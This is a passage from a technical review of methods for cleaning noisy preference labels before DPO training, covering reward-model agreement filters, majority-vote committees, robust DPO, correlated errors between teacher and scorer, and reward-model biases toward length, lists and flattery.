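| Eight models trained on the data | remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Eight models trained on the data | swap | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
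| All six public models | remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six public models | swap | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority of the six | remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of the six | swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Five methods of finding doubtful pairs, the four in the table and one of the heuristics, had both a removal version and a swapping version. Removal scored higher than swapping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Swapping scored higher than leaving the data uncleaned in only three of 20, and one of those gains was 0.005.

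When the committee decided by majority on HelpSteer2, removing the flagged pairs raised the reward from 6.51 to 6.83, while swapping their labels lowered it to 5.46. If reversed labels were the only fault, swapping should have done nearly as well as removal. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and each of the six models errs independently on 20% of pairs. A majority of at least four then flags 90% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 2.5% of the remaining labels wrong, while swapping leaves 3.3% wrong but keeps all the data.

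Either the committee is wrong much more often than this, or many of the flagged pairs have a fault that swapping the labels cannot fix. Yeh and Li found signs of both when they read 50 flagged pairs and 50 others from HelpSteer2. Many of the flagged prompts were greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions without product data, and the answers were generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so swapping them added errors.

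#### One judge or a majority of six

On all four datasets, removing pairs by majority vote gave a higher reward than removing them by GPT-4o's verdict. Majority vote was also the only judge or reward-model method that beat no cleaning on every dataset. This is consistent with the calculation that a single independent judge with the same 20% error rate would have left 5.9% noise and discarded far more correct labels. The vote also took fairly little compute. For the 160,000 pairs of Anthropic-HH, it ran in under six hours on four H200 GPUs, while GPT-4o cost about $350.

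Yeh and Li offer another explanation, based on pairs in which both answers are harmful. They argue that GPT-4o has to pick one answer, so about half of these pairs stay in the dataset, whereas the committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove the pair. Under the voting rule, however, if six models voted at random, four or more would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than a single judge. Any advantage on harmful pairs must therefore come from votes that are not random.

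Requiring all six votes to discard a pair should remove too little. Under the same assumptions, it catches only 26% of the wrong labels and leaves a noise rate of 15.6%. In the benchmark, this rule did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority vote, which removes the same pairs plus others, raised it to 8.48. Label noise cannot easily explain this reversal. The students may have changed in some other way, such as how often they refuse, or the results may vary widely between training runs.

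#### The small gain on UltraFeedback

Cleaning helped least on UltraFeedback, the dataset most like the synthetic data in this pipeline because a language model supplied its labels. Only three of the 13 methods raised the average reward, and the best, removal by majority vote, raised it from 4.11 to 4.25. When Yeh and Li scored the same students with two other reward models, majority removal scored slightly higher than no cleaning under one, but no cleaning scored higher than all 13 methods under the other. On the remaining datasets, majority removal scored higher than no cleaning under both models.

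A low noise rate would explain the result. If 6% of the labels are wrong, in line with the estimate of Pan, Yang and colleagues, and the scorer errs independently on 20%, about 80% of the labels that an agreement filter drops are correct. Alternatively, the labels may contain many errors that the reward models share and therefore do not flag. Nobody knows the true labels, so the benchmark cannot separate these explanations or measure what share of wrong labels the filter catches and what share of correct ones it loses.

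#### How much to remove

Yeh and Li also varied the share of pairs removed from 10% to 40%, using the eight models trained on each dataset. On Anthropic-HH, removing 30% worked best. On UltraFeedback, the reward fell steadily from 3.99 with 10% removed to 3.73 with 40%, and every rate tested did worse than keeping all the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing pairs helped only at 20%.

They conclude that the best rate lies between 20% and 30%, but the pattern is irregular. For the heuristic they varied in the same way, removing 10% gave the highest reward on three of the four datasets. The main results for both methods use the best of the four rates on each dataset, which makes the methods look better than they would in practice, since a developer would have to choose the rate in advance.

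The benchmark's other measure is how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned student to be at least as good as the original on 200 test prompts. Ties count in favour of the cleaned student, so the break-even point is above 50%. On UltraFeedback, for example, removing the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps gave a win-or-tie rate of 68% even though the average reward fell.

Majority removal also worked well with other training methods, raising the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training method and dataset. It was less reliable with other student models. All five base models improved on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three improved on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

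#### Evidence for swapping

Cho and colleagues argue that removing reversed pairs wastes information, because a reversed pair is useful once it is known to be reversed. Their method uses the student's own margin to reverse the training direction on some pairs. In their tests on UltraFeedback, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student trained this way won an average of 59.0% of comparisons against plain DPO on four test sets. The average fell to 51.6% without the reversal step, and a version that only reduced the weight of doubtful pairs reached 53.4%.

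The reported comparison covers the four test sets on which each component's contribution was clearest, and none of the versions removed the doubtful pairs, so it does not contradict Yeh and Li directly. The method also swaps labels more cautiously than PrefCleanBench. It mixes the original and reversed losses, giving the reversed loss more weight as the evidence against the label grows. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, the method gave a reversed pair a higher reversal weight than an unreversed one about 73% of the time. That is enough to guide a partial correction, but swapping labels outright on such evidence would reverse many correct ones.

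### Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

Filtering has costs that do not appear in the noise rate. As *PORT* (2026) points out, it brings back the computation and the generalisation errors of a reward model, and it discards a whole pair even if only a few of the tokens are at fault. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, avoids both problems. It needs no reward model and keeps every pair, but it requires an estimate ε of the noise rate. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for the label as given and ℓ′ the loss for the swapped label. Then

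robust loss = [ (1 − ε) ℓ − ε ℓ′ ] / (1 − 2ε).

Refined DPO adds the loss for the swapped label, while robust DPO subtracts it so that the effect of wrong labels cancels on average. If each label is wrong with probability ε, averaging robust DPO's numerator over correct and reversed labels cancels the terms for the wrong direction. This leaves (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε times the loss for the true label, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives exactly the loss on clean data.

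Robust DPO corrects for label noise by increasing the weight of every pair. Plain DPO weights a pair by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the labelled order. Robust DPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to this weight. For an untrained student and an ε of 0.2, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.83, for wrong labels as well as correct ones. The student still moves in the right direction on average, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Using the same soft target of 1 − ε for all pairs instead reduces the weight to 0.3, so the student moves more slowly.

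The cancellation holds only on average, but a dataset usually has one label per pair. For a single pair, the robust loss has no lower limit, because −εℓ′ keeps falling as the student's implicit gap grows. A large student that can fit each pair separately may therefore learn a very large gap in favor of the wrong response on some mislabeled pairs.

#### When the assumed rate is wrong

The theory assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. If the true noise rate is a, the average robust loss equals the ordinary DPO loss with a noise rate of (a − ε) / (1 − 2ε). Assuming 10% when the true rate is 20% therefore leaves the equivalent of 12.5% noise. Assuming 20% when the true rate is 10% gives −17%, so the loss overcorrects and trains the student to be more certain than clean labels would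 justify.

In the main test of robust DPO, a GPT-2 model learnt to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, plain DPO reached 0.88 and the uniform soft target reached 0.83. On Anthropic-HH, without added noise and with ε set to 0.1, robust DPO improved a Llama 2 7B student's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO.

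The film-review test matches the method's assumptions exactly. In PrefCleanBench, where the noise is natural, robust DPO on uncleaned data scored below plain DPO on all four datasets (4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH, for example). Removing pairs by majority vote before training with robust DPO raised its scores on all four, but they stayed below those of plain DPO on uncleaned data. Poor tuning of ε may account for part of this gap, since robust DPO beat plain DPO when Luo and colleagues supplied the true noise rate.

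#### What a filter is worth

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that, with a noise rate of ε, robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as plain DPO on clean data for the same guarantee. That is about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

Inverting the result gives a rough estimate of a filter's value. 100 pairs with 20% noise are worth 36 clean ones. The agreement filter in the opening example leaves 68 pairs with 5.9% noise, which are worth 53. But if only 5% of the teacher's labels are wrong, the 100 unfiltered pairs are worth 81, and the 77 that pass the filter are worth only 73. On data that clean, filtering with a reward model that has a 20% error rate causes a net loss of information. The proof covers a simplified student trained with the correct ε, so these numbers are only a guide, but they are consistent with the small gain on UltraFeedback.

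### Errors that follow a rule

None of Gao and colleagues' three kinds of noise consistently favors one type of answer, but real errors often do. A teacher that prefers confident or short answers makes the same mistake on many pairs, and the student can learn that preference. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and systematic errors by reversing labels in Anthropic-HH either at random or by answer length, so that shorter answers appeared better. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia student and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly.

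| Share of labels reversed | Plain DPO, random | Plain DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

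Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered plain DPO's accuracy by one point, while reversing 10% based on length lowered it by almost 12. Dr. DPO, an earlier method designed for noisy labels, performed well with random reversals. When 20% or more of the labels were reversed based on length, its accuracy fell below plain DPO's and below the 50% expected from guessing. The test did not include Robust DPO.

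GAPO, the paper's proposed method, briefly shifts the student's weights in the direction that most reduces its average margin on the current batch. It then gives less weight in training to pairs whose margin collapses under this shift. GAPO held up best against label noise, but it did no better than plain DPO when 40% of labels were reversed by length. Its ability to find wrong labels is modest. With 20% of labels reversed at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were wrong. Deleting that fifth would lower the noise rate only to about 17.5%, whereas filtering with an independent reward model that errs on 20% of pairs would lower it to 5.9%.

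A correction with a single noise rate cannot handle errors like these. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and a teacher biased towards short answers mislabels 40% of those pairs and none of the others, which makes the overall noise rate 20%. Robust DPO with an ε of 0.2 then leaves the equivalent of 33% noise in the pairs where the longer answer is better and overcorrects the other half by the same amount, so the student still learns to favour short answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the probability that each pair's label is reversed from the pair's content.

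Some consistent errors do little damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded ratings, a systematic shift in the ratings barely changed accuracy on two benchmarks, whereas replacing ratings at random steadily lowered it. A labeller who is uniformly too generous still puts most answers in the right order. Consistent errors are harmful when they favour a feature, such as length, that differs between the two answers in a pair.

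An external reward model that doesn't share the short-answer teacher's bias would handle that teacher's errors much better than a fixed correction would. If the reward model errs on 20% of pairs regardless of length, the agreement filter again keeps 68% of the data with 5.9% noise, as it does for random errors. The remaining errors are all in pairs where the longer answer is better, and 14% of the kept labels for those pairs are wrong, down from 40% before filtering. If the reward model also prefers short answers, however, it will agree with many of the wrong labels that the filter should remove.

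## When the reward model makes the teacher's mistakes

When the teacher and the reward model both prefer the worse answer, an agreement filter keeps the pair with its wrong label. This is a false agreement. Its frequency depends on the two error rates and on the error correlation ρ, which measures how far the models err on the same pairs beyond what their error rates alone predict. If the teacher errs on a share a of the pairs and the reward model on a share b, then

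false agreement = ab + ρ √( a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) ).

The formula is the standard definition of correlation between two yes-or-no variables, rearranged. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to two models that judge the same claims. With ρ = 0 only ab remains, as in the earlier calculations with independent errors. An agreement filter drops the pairs on which the two models differ, so

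share kept = 1 − a − b + 2 × false agreement,

and the noise rate after filtering is the false agreement divided by the share kept. The table applies this to 100 pairs when both models err on 20%.

| Error correlation | Pairs kept | Wrong labels removed, out of 20 | Noise after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 76 | 12 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 84 | 8 | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 92 | 4 | 17.4% |
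| 1 | 100 | 0 | 20% |

The reward model makes 20 errors in every row, and only their location changes. When one of these errors moves from a correctly labelled pair to a wrongly labelled one, the filter keeps both pairs instead of dropping both. Each additional false agreement therefore raises the number of pairs kept by two.

A high pass rate is therefore poor evidence of quality. If the two models erred independently on just under 9% of pairs each, the filter would also keep 84% of the data, but the noise rate after filtering would be 0.9% instead of 14.3%.

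Estimating the teacher's error rate from how often it disagrees with the reward model has the same weakness. If the two models disagree on 25% of pairs and the reward model errs on 20%, the teacher's error rate is about 8% when their errors are independent, but about 26% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

When the reward model's errors are independent of the teacher's, filtering lowers the noise rate as long as the reward model is right more than half the time. If the errors are correlated, filtering with such a reward model can raise the noise rate. For example, if the teacher errs on 10% of pairs, the reward model errs on 30%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4, the filter drops an average of 23 out of every 100 pairs. Only 1.5 of those have wrong labels, so the noise rate rises from 10% to 11%.

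### A false claim that both models accept

A prompt might ask why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer confidently explains that the wall's length makes it stand out, while the other correctly states that nobody can see it from there. A teacher trained on many repetitions of the myth might mark the first answer as chosen, and a reward model trained on similar web text might score it two points higher.

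The agreement filter keeps this pair, and so does a gap filter with a minimum of one point. A weighted loss with the Bradley-Terry rule sets the target probability at 0.88. These rules use only the label and the scores, so they treat the pair like a correctly labelled pair with the same scores. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that shared errors are concentrated in material like this, with popular misconceptions and misleading surface cues that are difficult for every model.

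### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

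Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A developer who checks only the published origins of two models could miss a connection like this.

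The 60% figure is not a value for ρ, because a preference pair has only one wrong choice, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. How well a filter works depends on how often both models are wrong on the same pair.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to ρ. They calculate

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

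where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. The measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. For two equally accurate models that give definite verdicts on pairs, the measure equals ρ.

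Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate groups made more similar errors on both of the test's question sets. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. If reward models follow the same pattern, replacing a weak teacher and a weak reward model with strong ones lowers both error rates but makes the remaining errors overlap more.

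Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement directly, on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The team read the verdicts both from the probability that the model would answer "yes" and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same share of claims. Two models accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases according to their outputs and 9.1% according to the probes. The error correlation was 0.25 for the outputs and 0.28 for the probes, so the probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

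Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models in two of the five families were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without these two families, cross-family pairing lowered false agreement by one percentage point with the first type of probe and still made almost no difference with the second.

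The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models err on 20% of pairs, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the noise after filtering from 12.3% to 10.7%. By comparison, false agreement in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29% across model pairs and datasets. Measuring the two models directly is therefore much more informative than knowing their families.

### Judges of different designs

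A developer might expect a scorer that works differently from the teacher to be more independent of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which write explanations with their verdicts. All the judges graded the same material, including essays and chatbot replies, on the same criteria, and the study used human ratings as the reference.

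The team took the 12 errors on which Jev was most confident from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The three inexpensive language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items and repeated Jev's error in 242 (96.0%). If the errors were independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. When the team replaced Jev with Decider, an open model of the same kind from Perplexity, the three inexpensive models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

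The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident. This is a problem for gap filters, which treat a wide gap as a sign that a label is reliable. If reward models behave like Jev, raising the minimum gap removes many of the errors that the two models do not share but keeps the shared ones.

Some of these "errors" may be questionable. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case the judges failed together because they all lacked the same information. A shared training source could also explain why they failed together. Decider's released training code labels synthetic examples with a close relative of the OpenAI judge, and Jev's developer does not disclose its training data.

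### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement directly requires trusted labels. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute, the consistency floor. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error that researchers can count without knowing which claim is true.

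Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model is wrong but consistent, so its answers look like those of a model that is right.

After the team corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the floor detected 30% to 78% of the false agreements between model outputs, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and the floor could certify a false share of 2% to 11%.

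The paper also proves that no better lower bound exists without labels or further assumptions. The only guaranteed upper bound on false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. Adding judges would not by itself solve this problem, because disagreement within a panel cannot rank the errors that all its members accept, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

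For preference data, the natural pair of opposites is "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". A prompted judge that compares answers side by side can contradict itself when the developer swaps their order. If the teacher labels pairs in the same way, the developer can count the cases where both contradict themselves and use that count as a floor on the errors they share. A scalar reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot rank A above B and also B above A. Its floor is therefore always zero, however many errors it shares with the teacher, and cannot be used to judge the quality of the filter.

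### Experiments that vary how closely the models are related

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closest to a direct test of a related filter. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge one another's solutions. Rejecting the solutions that the second model marks as wrong is an agreement filter for single answers instead of pairs. The paper's main measure is

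verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct,

which is the same as the fall in the noise rate. When both models err on 20% of items, the gain is 14 points with independent errors and 6 points with a correlation of 0.5.

The gain from checking solutions was smallest when a model checked its own, slightly larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when the two models came from different families. Models that were better at solving the problems also judged solutions more accurately overall, but checking their own solutions helped them no more than it helped weaker models. The stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families.

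The team also found that the more closely two models' solutions resembled each other as text, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the models came from different families.

Shared errors may not account for all of this, because a model that has already checked its work leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

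Verification helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, and least on tasks where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The Great Wall example belongs to the second group, since a model that has learned the myth can't catch the error by redoing a calculation.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in judges. Nine models judged free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers, and they gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

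In a second experiment, the same team had small models label training examples for larger students, in 12 combinations and on 15 tasks. The students' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points from 75.1%, and it rose more when the labeller and the student made different errors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The experiment varied the pairing of labeller and student, not of teacher and filter, and neither correlation establishes causation. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

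#### Degrees of kinship

*Preference Leakage* varies, in steps, how closely the judge is related to the student's teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one on answers from GPT-4o and one on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two judges then compared the students. The score measures how far a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges.

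| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was large for closely related models and small for distantly related ones. When the team used DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini, the score for the same model fell to 5.2%. These scores measure bias in grading a trained student, not error correlations, so they can't be used in the formula. A low score is also ambiguous. As a pair, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored about zero with the Mistral students, which could mean that neither judge favoured its own student or that both had the same preferences.

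*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested judges for a dental hygiene coach, found no sign that Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured the output of students trained on Claude-generated data. If it did, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the amount of training data grew, but no measure changed as predicted in both students. However, even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so the comparison could miss a bias that was already fully present at that size.

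#### What does not carry over to preference pairs

None of these studies filters one teacher's preference pairs with several equally accurate scorers, some related to the teacher and some not, and then trains students on the results. Most use claims or questions with a fixed correct answer, whereas many preference pairs differ in tone, completeness or helpfulness. Most also test general language models rather than scalar reward models trained on comparisons. The value of ρ for a real preference filter is therefore unknown.

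The correlation between the teacher's errors and the reward model's may be higher than the figure of about 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured. They note that errors may correlate more strongly when one model judges another's text, a case they did not test. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions and more on open-ended tasks such as writing. However, a reward model trained on human comparisons has learnt from information that the teacher may never have had, which could lower the correlation.

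### When the related scorer is also the better one

A developer may have to choose between an accurate scorer related to the teacher and a less accurate one that is unrelated. The formula shows that the related scorer can be better. The table is for a teacher that errs on 20% of pairs.

| Reward model's errors | Error correlation | Pairs kept | Noise after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 62% | 9.7% |
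| 20% | 0 | 68% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 79% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 84% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 88% | 10.4% |

A scorer related to the teacher that errs on 10% of pairs leaves less noise than an independent one that errs on 30%, as long as the correlation between its errors and the teacher's is below 0.53. It also keeps far more data. Compared with an independent scorer that errs on 20%, it leaves less noise only if that correlation is below 0.22.

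Fully independent scorers may not exist, though, so a fairer comparison assumes some correlation for both candidates. With the figures from Gorbett and colleagues' first type of probe, a scorer from another family with 20% errors and a correlation of 0.26 leaves 10.7% noise. A scorer from the teacher's own family with 10% errors and a correlation of 0.36 leaves 7.6%. Halving the error rate reduces noise much more here than changing the family does.

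The scorer's error rate needs to be measured on pairs from this teacher. Lu and colleagues show that a model can be accurate on average and still accept too many wrong answers from related models, so a public benchmark with answers from many models may understate the errors a scorer makes on a related teacher's answers.

Two studies support giving accuracy priority, but neither tests the choice directly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, scored no higher than Claude in a fresh session. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the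 improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The planted errors may also differ from the ones Claude makes by itself, which limits what the test can show about shared blind spots.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from one model. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices. In reinforcement learning with PPO, however, reward models built from a different starting model than the student often failed to improve it, even when they had high benchmark scores. Filtering is more like choosing among finished answers than like PPO, so the first result is probably the better guide. Both results concern the reward model's relation to the model that generates the answers, and neither measures how often a reward model agrees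 with a teacher's wrong labels.

The formula also counts every wrong label equally, which makes a related scorer look better than it is. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20 pairs out of 100, five because it prefers flattery and 15 for unrelated reasons. If a related scorer errs only on the five flattery pairs, the filter keeps 85 pairs with 5.9% noise. An independent scorer that errs on 20% of pairs also leaves 5.9% noise, in 68 pairs. But all the errors left by the related scorer favour flattery, so flattery errors make up 5.9% of its pairs, compared with only 1.5% for the independent scorer.

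Systematic errors can do much more damage than random ones, as Cho, Kim and Kim found when they reversed labels by answer length. A reward model related to the teacher may therefore leave fewer wrong labels overall but still produce a worse student if the remaining errors all reinforce the same habit.

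## Preferences the reward model passes to the student

A filter can change what the student learns even when every label it keeps is correct. Any feature that raises an answer's score becomes more common among the chosen answers, whether or not it makes them better.

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 pairs and labels them all correctly. Each pair has a 200-word answer and a 300-word answer, and the longer one is better in exactly half of the pairs. The true differences in quality are spread evenly from 0 to 2 points. The reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 0.3 points to the longer answer. Its preferences still match 92.5% of the labels.

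| Minimum reward gap | Pairs kept | Pairs whose chosen answer is longer | Average length, chosen | Average length, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 50% | 250 words | 250 words |
| 0 | 925 | 54% | 254 words | 246 words |
| 1 | 500 | 65% | 265 words | 235 words |
| 1.5 | 250 | 80% | 280 words | 220 words |

The noise rate is zero in every row, so reading the kept pairs one by one would not reveal a bad one. The imbalance grows with the threshold because a short answer needs a larger quality advantage than a long one to reach it. The LLM-jp team's length-ratio limit of 1.5 would keep all 1,000 pairs.

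DPO can turn a moderate imbalance in the data into a large change in the student's behavior. If length were the only difference the student could learn from, the loss on the 500 pairs in the third row would be lowest when the student gave the longer answer a 65% chance of being better. With β = 0.1, its odds of writing the longer answer instead of the shorter one would rise by a factor of about 490. A real student also learns from differences in quality, which explain the labels better, so the actual shift should be much smaller.

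Weighted losses pass on the same preference. For a quality difference of 1, the Bradley-Terry target is 0.79 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.67 if it is shorter. Building new pairs from many samples can strengthen the effect. Suppose length and quality vary independently and normally, and one standard deviation of length adds 0.3 times as much to the score as one standard deviation of quality. On average, the higher-scoring of two samples is then 0.3 standard deviations longer than the other, and the highest-scoring of 64 is 1.3 standard deviations longer than the lowest-scoring.

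### Length, formatting and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five such preferences, for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite the answers to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote those answers to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people compared each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same public dataset and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

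The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so their preference for lists is not necessarily a fault. They disagreed with the majority more than half of the time on jargon and vagueness. People chose flattering answers in about 50% of cases, and the reward models did so about as often. The prompted judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, so in this test a prompted judge would have passed on more flattery than a trained reward model.

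Part of the cause is the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. A reward model can learn to use lists as a shortcut for judging answers. Averaged across the five features, the exaggeration correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences.

The direction of a bias can also differ between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the short correct ones 171 and the long correct ones 477. An older reward model built on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several recent models picked it more often when it was short, and sometimes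 ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected. A filter built on one of the recent models could make the student's answers shorter.

All five models also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and between two wrong answers they preferred the more confident one. A filter with this bias discards good pairs in which the chosen answer admits doubt, and the student learns from the remaining pairs to sound sure. The team also found that reward models favour or penalise text that resembles the style of particular language models. When the two answers in a pair come from different models, their scores therefore partly reflect which model wrote them.

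Flattery is harder to separate from helpfulness, since agreeing with a user is often right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a set of prompts that each contain a user's misconception. For each prompt, it compares the scores that public reward models give to 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the mistake. On a significant share of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

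Written instructions do not reliably prevent labels from favouring flattery. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma labelled pairs using a constitution, a set of written principles, that explicitly discouraged flattery. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave flattery a positive weight. This reward model adds up scores for named behaviours, so the researchers could see the weight and constrain it to be zero or negative. Most scalar reward models do not have separate weights for named behaviours that can be inspected.

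Developers can reduce some of these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one, which lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering scores on a general benchmark. Fein and colleagues changed reward models without retraining them. They averaged the internal activations separately for answers with and without a feature, took the difference as a direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer. It worked less well for flattery and writing style, probably because no single direction represents them.

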